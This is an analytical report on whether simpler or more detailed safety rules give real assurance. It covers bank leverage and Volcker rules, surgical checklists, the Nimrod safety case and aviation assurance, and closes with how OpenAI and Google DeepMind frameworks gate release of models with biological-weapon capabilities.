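In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) studied banks in the European Union from 2005 to 2014. They compared banks whose leverage ratio (capital as a share of assets) was below 3%, the expected minimum, with banks above it, before and after the Basel Committee announced its plan for the Basel III leverage ratio in December 2009. After the announcement, banks below 3% increased their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. Banks further below the minimum added more risk, with an estimated increase of 1.1 points for a bank with a ratio of 2.5% and 3.4 points for one with 1.5%. Banks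 below 3% also raised their leverage ratios by about 0.4 to 1.1 points more than they otherwise would have, a large increase from such a low starting point.

The risk-weighted requirement limits how far a bank can go in this direction. With a leverage minimum of 3% and a risk-weighted minimum of 8%, the leverage ratio is the tighter rule only while a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%. The bank can take more risk without needing more capital until it reaches that level, after which riskier assets raise its requirement.

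To weigh the extra risk against the extra capital, Acosta Smith and colleagues used 252 cases in which banks had failed, needed state support or merged in distress. They report that a one-point increase in the leverage ratio cut the odds of distress by 43% to 51%, although their published coefficients convert to about 35% to 40%. A one-point increase in risk-weighted assets raised the odds by only 1% to 3.5%. They then simulated raising every bank with a leverage ratio below 3% to that minimum while making its assets riskier.

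| Assumed rise in risk-weighted assets | Change in average probability of distress |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points, near the estimate | −86% |
| 6 percentage points | −69% |
| As far as the risk-weighted rule allows | −48% |

The last figure is only weakly significant. The benefit was also less certain for banks that already had more capital. When banks with ratios of 4% to 5% were raised to 5% in the simulation and took as much risk as the rules allowed, distress fell by an average of 17%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

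These failures are simulated, and the banks were reacting to an announced minimum that was not yet law. The study also measures risk by risk weights, which banks using their own models have tended to understate, so its estimates may miss some of the added risk.

Choi and colleagues judged the American version less favourably. The supplementary leverage ratio requires the largest American banks to hold capital equal to at least 3% of the total of their assets and many off-balance-sheet exposures. An "enhanced" version raised the figure to 5% for the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. In September 2014 regulators settled how to measure exposures, but the rule took effect only in 2018. Choi and colleagues compared the 15 banks it covered with the 18 next largest. At the end of 2013, all 15 exceeded the risk-weighted requirement by at least two percentage points, but six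 were below the leverage requirement they would later face.

From late 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the other banks. A bank could raise its average yield by selling safe bonds, so Choi and colleagues also examined holdings of individual securities. They found that the banks closest to the limit had increased their holdings of high-yielding securities by about 8% relative to banks outside the rule. There was no similar shift in loans, perhaps because a bank can buy a riskier bond quickly but takes much longer to find a riskier borrower it understands. The banks also appeared to shift towards securities with higher risk weights, but this effect disappeared when the researchers allowed for a possible change after 2014 in how bank size affected risk.

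The most constrained banks raised their capital by about 1.3% of assets relative to the comparison group, but it is unclear whether they became less likely to fail. The cost of insuring the covered banks' debt against default rose relative to the comparison group, as did the price sensitivity of options that pay out if a bank's shares halve in value. Shares in the most constrained banks, however, became less volatile. Choi and colleagues conclude that the rule limited leverage but didn't seem to make the banks safer.

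The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, banks near the limit added capital and took somewhat more risk. Acosta Smith and colleagues found that an extra percentage point of capital helps most when a bank has very little, and helps less once it has about 5%. Many of the European banks started with very little capital, while the biggest American banks had to reach 5%. A modest leverage minimum may therefore make the banks with the least capital much safer, while a higher one may do less for banks that are already stronger.

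Neither study isolates the effect of simplicity, because the new limits also made the rules stricter. One comparison in the European data comes close. Banks that fell short of Basel III's new risk-weighted requirement reduced risk-weighted assets by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of total assets, while banks that fell short of the leverage ratio increased them. The reduction is a less robust finding than the increase, and banks may have achieved some of it by lowering their risk estimates. But it supports the old prediction that banks take more risk under a flat limit and less under a graded one. Both studies also test a leverage ratio alongside risk weights, so they can't show what banks would do under a leverage ratio alone.

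### Duffie's objection

A leverage ratio also discourages banks from very safe, high-volume business. The main example is the repo market, where investors borrow cash overnight against government bonds. Big banks borrow cash from one client and lend it to another. Because the bonds protect the lender, the risk-weighted capital requirement is close to zero, but under a 5% leverage ratio a bank needs $5 of capital for each $100 it lends this way.

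In *Post-Crisis Bank Regulations and Financial Market Liquidity* (2018), the economist Darrell Duffie explains why shareholders resist putting up equity for a trade even when it loses nothing. Suppose they put up $5 to support $100 of safe loans, and the extra cushion makes the bank's existing debt worth 10 cents more. That gain comes at the shareholders' expense, so they will want the trade to earn at least 0.1%. Safe repo lending often earned less than that. According to *Why the leverage ratio distorts market-making*, an article on Risk.net, the gap between borrowing and lending rates in the US Treasury repo market rose from about 0.03 to more than 0.16 percentage points after the supplementary leverage ratio was introduced, and trading volumes fell sharply.

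Duffie attributes only part of this to capital rules. Investors stopped assuming that governments would rescue big banks, so they charged the banks more to borrow, and he argues that this would have made safe trades less attractive even without capital rules. He thinks the gains from a safer financial system have easily exceeded the harm to markets, and he proposes relaxing the leverage ratio while raising risk-weighted requirements, so that the system keeps at least as much capital as before.

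His proposal depends on reliable risk weights, and the German evidence gives reason to doubt banks' own estimates. But the objection is strongest for repo and short-term government debt, for which the regulator could set a low weight without relying on the bank's estimate. Longer-term government bonds are riskier, as Silicon Valley Bank's losses showed.

The one natural trial ran from April 2020 to March 2021, when the Federal Reserve let large banking groups leave Treasury bonds and deposits at the central bank out of the leverage ratio. Better Markets (2025), which campaigns for stricter financial rules, cites Fed research that found a negligible effect on banks' Treasury trading. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, from the big banks' lobby group, the Financial Services Forum, cites a 2024 paper by Boston Fed economists that found dealers facing a tighter leverage limit held fewer Treasuries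 and that trading them became more expensive. Both findings could be right, because banks knew the exemption was temporary and had little reason to rebuild a business that might become unprofitable again within a year.

### The American easing of 2025

In June 2025, American regulators proposed cutting the enhanced leverage ratio, and they adopted the change that November, effective April 2026. They replaced the flat extra 2% for the most systemically important banking groups with half of each group's "surcharge", an addition to its risk-weighted requirement based on a score for how much damage its failure would do. This lowered the requirement for these groups from 5% to between about 3.5% and 4.25%. *Reforming Leverage Ratios Is Critically Necessary*, from the securities industry association SIFMA, notes that the Basel standard already set the buffer this way, and argues for also exempting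 Treasuries altogether, which regulators didn't do.

A capital rule can affect a parent group and the banks inside it very differently. At the proposal stage, regulators estimated that required capital would fall by about $213 billion, or 27%, for the deposit-taking banks, but by only about $13 billion, or 1.4%, for their parent groups, because other rules would then constrain the parents. A parent can't necessarily pay all of the $213 billion to its shareholders, but it can move capital from the insured bank to riskier parts of the group.

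Supporters of the change expect banks to use the freed capital for Treasury trading. American Banker's *Stability is the SLR proposal's goal — but it's no guarantee* reports that legal observers doubt they will. Policy Interns' *Regulating in the Dark* (2025) explains that the change frees capital for every low-risk activity, including those that pay better than Treasury trading. An exemption for Treasuries would have targeted that trading more directly, but it would have turned the leverage ratio into a crude set of risk weights, with 0% for government bonds and 100% for everything else.

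### The Volcker rule

After the crisis, Volcker, who had retired from the Federal Reserve, proposed that banks with government-insured deposits stop speculating with their own money. President Obama adopted the idea in January 2010. The rule took up about ten pages of the Dodd-Frank Act, and the final regulation, with its explanatory notes, filled 272 pages of the *Federal Register* in 2014. Most of those pages explain the agencies' choices and aren't binding, but the binding part was still long and difficult.

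Much of the length came from activities that Congress wanted to allow:

- Market-making, in which a bank buys what clients want to sell and holds it until another client wants it. Without this, companies and investors would find bonds harder to trade.
- Underwriting, in which a bank buys newly issued securities to sell on to investors.
- Hedging, in which a bank takes a position to offset a risk it already has.
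- Trading in US government debt, which Congress exempted to protect the market in which the government borrows. Japan and Canada, among others, objected that their own bonds had no such protection, and regulators added a limited exemption for foreign government debt.

A bank may buy the same bond on the same day to speculate, to serve a client or to hedge, and an outsider can't observe which purpose it has. The regulators looked for evidence of purpose instead. They presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was speculative unless the bank could show otherwise. They also limited market-making to the demand a bank could reasonably expect from clients, and made the banks that traded the most report a set of statistics. After JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on positions it had described as hedges, the regulators also required each hedge to address specific, identifiable risks.

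The Volcker rule was therefore never a simple control, even though the idea behind it is simple. A cap on trading assets as a share of total assets would have been much easier to check, but it would also have restricted useful market-making.

The Volcker Rule appears to have made corporate bonds harder to trade after a downgrade. In *The Volcker Rule and Market-Making in Times of Stress* (2018), Bao, O'Hara and Zhou found that the dealers it covered cut back their market-making and other dealers didn't fully replace them. This doesn't settle whether the rule was worthwhile, since they didn't measure how much it reduced the risk of bank failures.

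In 2018, Congress exempted most banks with no more than $10 billion of assets if their trading assets and liabilities were no more than 5% of total assets. For these banks, two figures from the accounts replaced a test of purpose. Regulators revised the rule for other banks in 2019, sorting them into three tiers by the size of their trading. They dropped the presumption that positions held for less than 60 days were speculative, and instead presumed that positions held for 60 days or more were not short-term trading. They also presumed that a bank was making markets legitimately if it stayed within risk limits it had set itself, subject to review. A further revision in 2020 allowed more investment in venture capital and credit funds. Compliance became easier, partly because regulators now accept more of a bank's own account of what it is doing.

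### Simpler rules for small banks

A regulator can also keep detailed rules for large banks and offer small banks simpler ones. The United States has done this since 2020 with the community bank leverage ratio. A bank with less than $10 billion of assets, little trading and limited off-balance-sheet business can choose to hold capital of more than 9% of its assets instead of calculating risk-weighted ratios. Congress lowered the requirement to 8% during the pandemic, and the requirement returned to 9% in 2022.

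Only about two in five eligible banks had joined the simpler regime by 2025, partly because it can require more capital. A bank that stays with risk weights generally needs capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets to count as well capitalised. If its average risk weight is 70%, that comes to 7% of total assets, and joining the simpler regime would raise the requirement to 9%. Many banks also have software that already calculates the risk-weighted ratios, so they would save little by stopping.

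Another problem is that the regime is optional, and the banks with the strongest reason to choose it are those for which a regulator would most want to keep a risk-weighted requirement. On these figures, the leverage ratio requires less capital than risk weights only for banks with an average risk weight above 90%. In November 2025, regulators proposed to lower the minimum to 8%, which would reduce that break-even point to 80%, and to give banks that fall below the minimum a year to recover instead of six months. More banks would probably join, but for banks already in the regime, the lower minimum would loosen the requirement without making it simpler.

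Britain instead started from its existing rules and mostly removed what small banks didn't need. When the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, began this "Strong and Simple" project in 2021, it also described another option, which was to write a much shorter set of rules and make them stricter to compensate. The regime is open to banks and building societies with up to £20 billion of assets, mainly domestic business, little trading and no internal models. Simpler liquidity and disclosure rules came in 2024, and simpler capital rules are due in January 2027.

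These banks will keep risk weights, but a single buffer will replace the several they now hold on top of their minimum requirement. The British regime is therefore less simple than the American one, but it affects which loans a bank prefers less, because riskier loans will still need more capital.

### Official simplification in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the European Central Bank proposed simplifying EU bank rules. Banks in the EU must meet several overlapping capital buffers, set by different authorities for different purposes. The ECB would merge these into two, one that stays in place and one that authorities can release in a downturn. It would also reduce the leverage ratio framework from four elements to two, a 3% minimum and a single buffer, which could be zero for smaller banks. More small banks would qualify for lighter rules. The ECB says these changes should preserve banks'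 resilience. Most of them need new EU legislation.

US regulators have changed how much capital they would require several times while trying to complete the last part of Basel III. Their 2023 plan would have raised large banks' required capital by about 16%. After strong opposition from banks, the Federal Reserve outlined a version in 2024 that would have raised it by about 9% for the biggest banks. In March 2026, under new leadership, regulators proposed a replacement that would give the largest banks one set of risk-weighted calculations instead of two and slightly reduce capital overall. The Bank of England also lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital in December 2025, from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets, without simplifying the rules.

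| Change | Complexity | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| US enhanced leverage ratio, 2025 | Slightly higher, because a score replaces a flat figure | Lower |
| Volcker rule revisions, 2018–20 | Much lower for small banks, mixed for others | Lower |
| US community bank leverage ratio at 9% | Much lower | Higher for most banks that join, lower for those with the riskiest mix |
| Proposed cut in that ratio to 8% | Lower only for banks that newly join | Lower |
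| UK Strong and Simple | Lower | Roughly unchanged, by design |
| ECB proposals, 2025 | Lower | Roughly unchanged, by design |
| US capital proposal, 2026 | Lower for the largest banks | Slightly lower |
| Bank of England benchmark, 2025 | Unchanged | Lower |

The ECB's promise will be hard to verify until authorities set the size of the merged buffers. Adding the old buffers together would leave every bank's total unchanged. But the merger is partly meant to remove overlaps, so if authorities decide that two buffers cover the same risk, they will have a reason to make the new one smaller than the two combined.

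## Experiments and accident inquiries on how people follow safety rules

Regulators who simplify a rulebook usually hope that people will make fewer mistakes with it. Researchers can't test this from banks' financial accounts, because a bank's capital ratio combines the effects of honest mistakes, gaming and real changes in risk. In an experiment, they can give people a rule and a set of facts, remove any reason to cheat, and count the errors.

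### Errors in applying a capital rule

Colliard and Georg ran such an experiment online in early 2021 with finance students at HEC Paris who had taken a course on bank regulation. Each student saw a simplified bank balance sheet next to a made-up rule in the style of Basel I and had to work out the bank's risk-weighted assets. The researchers used a computer to generate 38 rules at random, then removed contradictions and ambiguities. After a practice round, each student worked through nine rules without feedback and earned bonus marks for correct answers. The 118 students in the final sample gave 1,062 answers.

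The complexity scores came from software research. In 1977 the computer scientist Maurice Halstead proposed measuring a program by counting its operators, which do something ("if", "and", "="), and its operands, which the operators act on. In a capital rule, "shall have" is an operator, while "bank" and "20%" are operands. Software researchers test whether such measures predict programmers' mistakes, and Colliard and Georg tested whether theirs predicted the students' mistakes.

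The students got 68.6% of the answers right. Everyone answered correctly on the two easiest rules, but only 37.5% of answers on the hardest rule were correct. Among rules of the same length, one extra requirement cut the chance of a correct answer from 68.6% to 53.8%. The number of distinct operands mattered more for speed. Correct answers took 132 seconds on average, and each extra operand added about 13 seconds.

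Banks seem to face both problems. According to HEC Paris, the survey of European banks' compliance costs found that large and medium-sized banks were more sensitive to the number of rules, while small banks were more sensitive to the range of concepts they had to learn.

Colliard and Georg also used their results to estimate how many risk classes a capital rule should have. More classes let the rule match risk more closely but cause more mistakes. Their fitted equation for the chance of applying a rule with *k* classes correctly is:

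$$P(\text{correct}) = N(2.877 - 0.507\,k)$$

*N* is the same bell-curve function as in Basel II's capital formula. The table applies this equation and a similar one for time.

| Risk classes | Chance of a correct answer | Seconds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 44 |
| 2 | 97% | 60 |
| 3 | 91% | 76 |
| 4 | 80% | 92 |
| 5 | 63% | 108 |
| 6 | 43% | 124 |

In Colliard and Georg's model of a bank, three classes gave the best result, two fewer than Basel I had. The model assumes that any mistake produces a completely random capital requirement. Real mistakes are often small, and assuming smaller mistakes would favour more classes. Colliard and Georg present the exercise as a proof of concept and recommend repeating the experiment with bankers, lawyers and regulators on rules that are under discussion.

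The students also had no colleague to check their work, and banks do these sums with software. Software prevents slips in arithmetic, but if a programmer misreads the rule, the software will repeat the mistake for every loan. The experiment recorded answers and times but not the students' confidence. It therefore shows that people misapply rules with more requirements, but not whether they notice their mistakes, which is what matters for false assurance.

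### The surgical checklist

People can understand a rule and still not follow it. The best-studied example comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a 19-item checklist for operating teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and where to operate, and later counts the sponges. The checklist has few branches and requires only one estimate, a rough one of blood loss, so it is close to a simple control.

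Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, four in high-income countries and four in poorer ones. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Its apparent success led hospitals around the world to adopt it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, which required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

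| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, high-income hospitals | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Deaths, lower-income hospitals | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Complications, all eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The fall in deaths at the four high-income hospitals could also have been due to chance, but complications there fell significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

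One explanation for the Ontario results is that teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported using the list in 99% or 100% of operations. These reports often came from an operating-room nurse, and the figures are from 2013, about three years after most hospitals had adopted the list. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist covered in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Researchers who watch or audit operations often find much lower use. Melekie and Getahun (2015), in *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, found that teams at an Ethiopian hospital used the checklist in only 112 of 282 operations. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, an observational study, also found shortfalls, which varied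 between surgical specialties.

Ontario's results would fit either an effective checklist that teams seldom used or a weak one that they always used. If the checklist prevents a third of deaths when used properly, as the figures for the high-income hospitals suggest, and Ontario's teams used it properly in 40% of operations, deaths would have fallen by roughly 13%. That is compatible with the measured fall of about 9%, because the margin of error ran from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

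Ontario's patients may also have had less to gain, since about six in ten had day surgery. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* found almost 30% lower odds of death after a Chilean hospital adopted the checklist, and suggests that the benefit depends on how much room a hospital has to improve. But among Ontario's emergency patients, more than 4% of whom died, deaths also fell by only about 9%, and the drop was again not statistically significant.

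The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the effect. It had no comparison hospitals, so the checklist's measured effect would have included anything else that improved care during those months. Besides providing the checklist, the researchers told each local leader where care was weak, helped to train staff and visited every site. Urbach and colleagues point out that only programmes with team training or a wider set of checklists had matched the original results. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals they studied had used some special programme to introduce the list.

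A randomised trial gives better evidence that the checklist can work. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopt it in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a drop that could have been chance. Haynes and Gawande, two of the checklist's developers, argued in a *BMJ* debate that its benefits are not overstated and described it as a tool to help teams perform better. Their opponents complained that hospitals had adopted many safety programmes without convincing evidence.

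The most plausible explanation is that the checklist helps when staff use it to talk to each other, and that a legal duty to report its use doesn't ensure that they do. An official can easily check whether a nurse recorded a completed list, but not whether the surgeon listened. Even a one-page rule therefore gave false assurance to anyone who took Ontario's compliance rates of nearly 100% as proof of safer surgery.

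### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, or leaked from a pipe joint, and touched a very hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The danger had built up over two decades. The duct was in the original 1969 design, engineers added another hot section around 1979, and they fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in 1989.

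The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe to fly. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was the best chance to find the flaw. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", and Haddon-Cave found that their work became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. BAE Systems presented the task as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without checking it properly. The safety case covered the compartment where the fire started, but nobody recognised how dangerous that compartment was. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

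He recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that would be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and written by the people who ran the aircraft rather than by contractors. He also wanted a strong airworthiness regulator independent of the people running and paying for the aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them.

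Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm a decision somebody has already made. They think a good safety case records how engineers dealt with risks from the first design until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of a crash in testing is only part of the evidence. The Nimrod's safety case was written about three decades after the first design decisions. Its writers could only reconstruct those decisions, and they had good reason to expect a reassuring answer.

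Length was only one of the faults behind the accident, which is often cited as evidence against long safety documents. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation that had drawn attention away from airworthiness. People who took the aircraft's safety for granted might have missed the duct in a short document too. Length probably did more harm by hiding how little of the work was finished. A one-line count of unresolved hazards on the first page would have shown that to any senior officer, without cutting any detail from the engineering analysis.

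### Paperwork, limits and guides

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) examines cases in which safety activities made people more confident without telling them anything new about the danger. This can happen when analysts would have reached the same conclusion whatever they found. This suggests that, before commissioning any safety document, an organisation could ask what result would lead it to stop or change the work. If no result would, the document can't justify more confidence, however thorough it is.

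Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) described a related problem in *Safety Clutter*, their name for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make operational work safer. They identify three sources:

- Duplication, as when a worker fills in several forms about the same hazard.
- Generalisation, as when a company applies a precaution for dangerous jobs to harmless ones.
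- Over-specification, as when a procedure dictates details that make no difference to the risk.

Useless safety work builds up because adding a rule is easier than removing one. A manager who adds a form after an accident appears responsible, while one who removes a form may be blamed for the next accident. This account is persuasive, but it rests on case examples rather than comparisons of injury rates. The examples show that useless safety work exists and persists, but not how much of a typical framework is useless.

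*Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research on safety rules at work and finds two opposing views of what a rule is. In the first, experts work out the safe way to do a job in advance, the rule is a fixed limit on what workers may do, and breaking it is misconduct. In the second, a rule is a guide that skilled people adapt to circumstances the rule-makers didn't foresee, and some departures are inevitable and useful. Hale and Borys see merit in both views. They recommend that organisations watch how people actually use a rule, discuss departures openly, and revise or scrap rules that don't fit the work.

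The checklist studies offer a small test of the second view. The eight hospitals adapted the list to their own routines, whereas 79 of the 92 Ontario hospitals that supplied copies used a national version and only nine had written their own. Urbach and colleagues found that the effect in Ontario hardly varied with the type of list, which suggests that adapting the list does not explain the difference in results.

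Adaptable rules also carry the risk that people will bend them for their own gain, which matters more for companies than for operating teams. A surgeon who skips a check usually saves a minute or two, but a bank that adapts a capital rule can save millions, so it will tend to adapt the rule in its own favor. A fixed limit is therefore easier to defend where the people following the rule profit from bending it and outsiders can't see their reasons. Most of the research on adaptable rules concerns workers who face the danger themselves, such as train drivers and chemical plant operators.

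### Why detailed rules work in aviation

Civil aviation has some of the most detailed safety rules and an excellent safety record. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimated the worldwide risk of death at one per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–22, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–77. This shows that elaborate frameworks don't always produce false assurance, but not that the detailed rules caused the improvement, since engines, navigation and training also improved over the same period.

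Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical software, describe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* how engineers assure a system such as an autopilot. Engineers first describe the aircraft and the conditions it will meet, then say what the system must do. They list the ways it could cause harm, set safety requirements to prevent them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. They specify how the system will work only after this check, then build it and verify that it meets the specification. A safety case connects the steps. If someone finds a new hazard along the way, the engineers repeat the earlier steps.

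According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification, even though engineers verify mostly by plain code review and testing. They trace all the accidents to the earlier work of finding hazards and setting requirements. Detailed rules therefore seem to work very well for making people build what they have specified, but much less well for helping them notice what they have left out. The Nimrod's safety case also failed because of what it left out, as did both of Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratios, which omitted losses on bonds.

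Three features of aviation help to correct such omissions. First, since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, not the aviation regulator. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Second, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't write or enforce aviation rules, so it has less reason to defend them. Third, manufacturers build the same type of aircraft for decades and need approval for design changes, so lessons from one year's flights usually still apply to the next year's aircraft.

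Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed how this arrangement can fail. Software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and in both crashes those readings were false. Aviation already had a simple rule, described by Bloomfield and Rushby, that no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure. But the rule applies only if engineers classify the failure as catastrophic, and Boeing had put MCAS in a lower category. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The regulator had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing.

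On the 737 MAX, a simple rule failed because its use depended on an estimate from Boeing, which gained if the estimate was low. Banks' own risk models had the same weakness. Boeing also changed the design slowly so that pilots of earlier 737s would need little new training, and this contributed to the failure.

### What AI assurance lacks

Bloomfield and Rushby compared this process with AI safety frameworks as they stood in late 2024 and found much of it missing.

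| In aviation | In AI, according to Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|
| Engineers know the aircraft, the crew and the flying conditions | Developers release general models for uses they can't list, often to untrained people |
| Engineers have a specification and understand how the system meets it | Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works |
| Separate devices and layers of defence limit the damage from a failure | Frameworks rely mainly on adjusting the model itself |
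| Engineers have methods for justifying very low failure rates | Tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) justify very little confidence |

The last row matters most for false assurance. Aviation requires the worst failures to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. If a system with a constant failure rate runs for *T* hours without failing, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. Showing a rate of one in a billion by testing alone would therefore take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Aviation engineers reach such low figures by combining tests with knowledge of how the system works, which AI developers lack. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore warn that making the methods for everyday software more thorough isn't enough to reach the necessary standard, and a longer report on the same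 kind of tests would have the same limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed remedy includes something close to a simple control. In a nuclear plant, engineers set safe ranges for a few outside measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow, and a separate protection system, called a guard, acts if a reading leaves its range. The guard doesn't need a detailed model of the reactor core. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building similar guards around AI models. They also prefer designs that make a danger impossible, which is a stronger safety argument than any estimate that the danger is unlikely. For example, a civil reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material.

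Guards work best where checking a result is easier than producing it. With a general AI model, it is hard to decide what to measure. A reactor's temperature has a known connection to the danger, but a harmful answer to a chemistry question may look much like a harmless one. Bloomfield and Rushby don't solve this problem. They also argue from long experience of other industries, not from trials on AI, and they recommend, among other remedies, a method for writing safety cases that they developed themselves.

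### What accident inquiries miss

Investigators usually start work after a disaster, so they learn what failed organisations had in common but not how many successful ones had the same faults. For example, if 900 companies have long safety documents, 100 have short ones, and 2% of each group has a serious accident in a year, investigators will find that 18 of the 20 companies with accidents had long documents, even though the length of the documents made no difference to the accident rate.

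Nobody has published that comparison for the Nimrod, and other military aircraft may have had equally poor safety cases and never crashed. Haddon-Cave could trace how the writers of the Nimrod's safety case missed the fault. This is good evidence about one accident, but he couldn't calculate how much a bad safety case raises the risk. Investigators also know which hazard caused the accident, while the writers had to find it among many others, so their omission looks more obvious afterwards than it would have at the time.

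No one holds an inquiry into an accident that a rule prevented, so studies of failure tend to make detailed rules look worse than they are. Studying only aviation would create the opposite bias, because people cite aviation for its success.

The checklist studies avoid this problem by counting every patient, including the large majority who survived. Airlines partly do the same with audits that put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observers regularly see crews make errors and depart from procedures, then land safely. An investigator who finds the same errors before a crash needs to compare it with those ordinary flights before concluding that the errors caused it.

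## What AI safety frameworks and laws require, and how they are graded

AI developers wrote their safety rules before any catastrophe that an inquiry could learn from, so nobody can compare the rules by their accident rates. Anyone judging the rules has to start with what a company commits to do in the text and whether an outsider could tell if it had done it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, surveys twelve published frameworks. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks both cover AI help with biological weapons, so that danger is a convenient example to follow from start to finish.

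### From a biological threat to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds for biology. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

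OpenAI first runs automated tests that cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The group can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory work or tests by outside experts.

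Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must protect it from theft and misuse. Staff list the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, choose a safeguard for each, and set a target for how well it should work. They might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor users or restrict access to people they trust. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

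The framework's clearest rule is that OpenAI must halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself writes the specification that ends the halt, and the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that version 2 left this specification for later. The issue became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

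Similarly, under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026, the company added a lower "tracked" level for help that could cause significant but not severe harm.

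Google DeepMind tests a new model before its first outside release, unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. Staff set an alert threshold meant to warn them before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, they assess how close it is to the critical level. They may then add safeguards, or move the threshold if they conclude that the model is still far from that level. A model at the critical level needs a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before outside release.

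The table sorts the steps for a new flagship model. A step rests on judgement if two informed people could follow the text, look at the same evidence and reach opposite answers.

| Step | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Define the threshold | Judgement | Judgement |
| Decide whether to test the model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Compare results with a preset level | Fixed | Partly judgement, because expert opinion can count |
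| Decide whether the model has reached the threshold | Judgement | Judgement |
| Choose safeguards | Judgement | Judgement |
| Decide whether the safeguards are good enough | Judgement | Judgement |
| Approve release | Judgement | Judgement |

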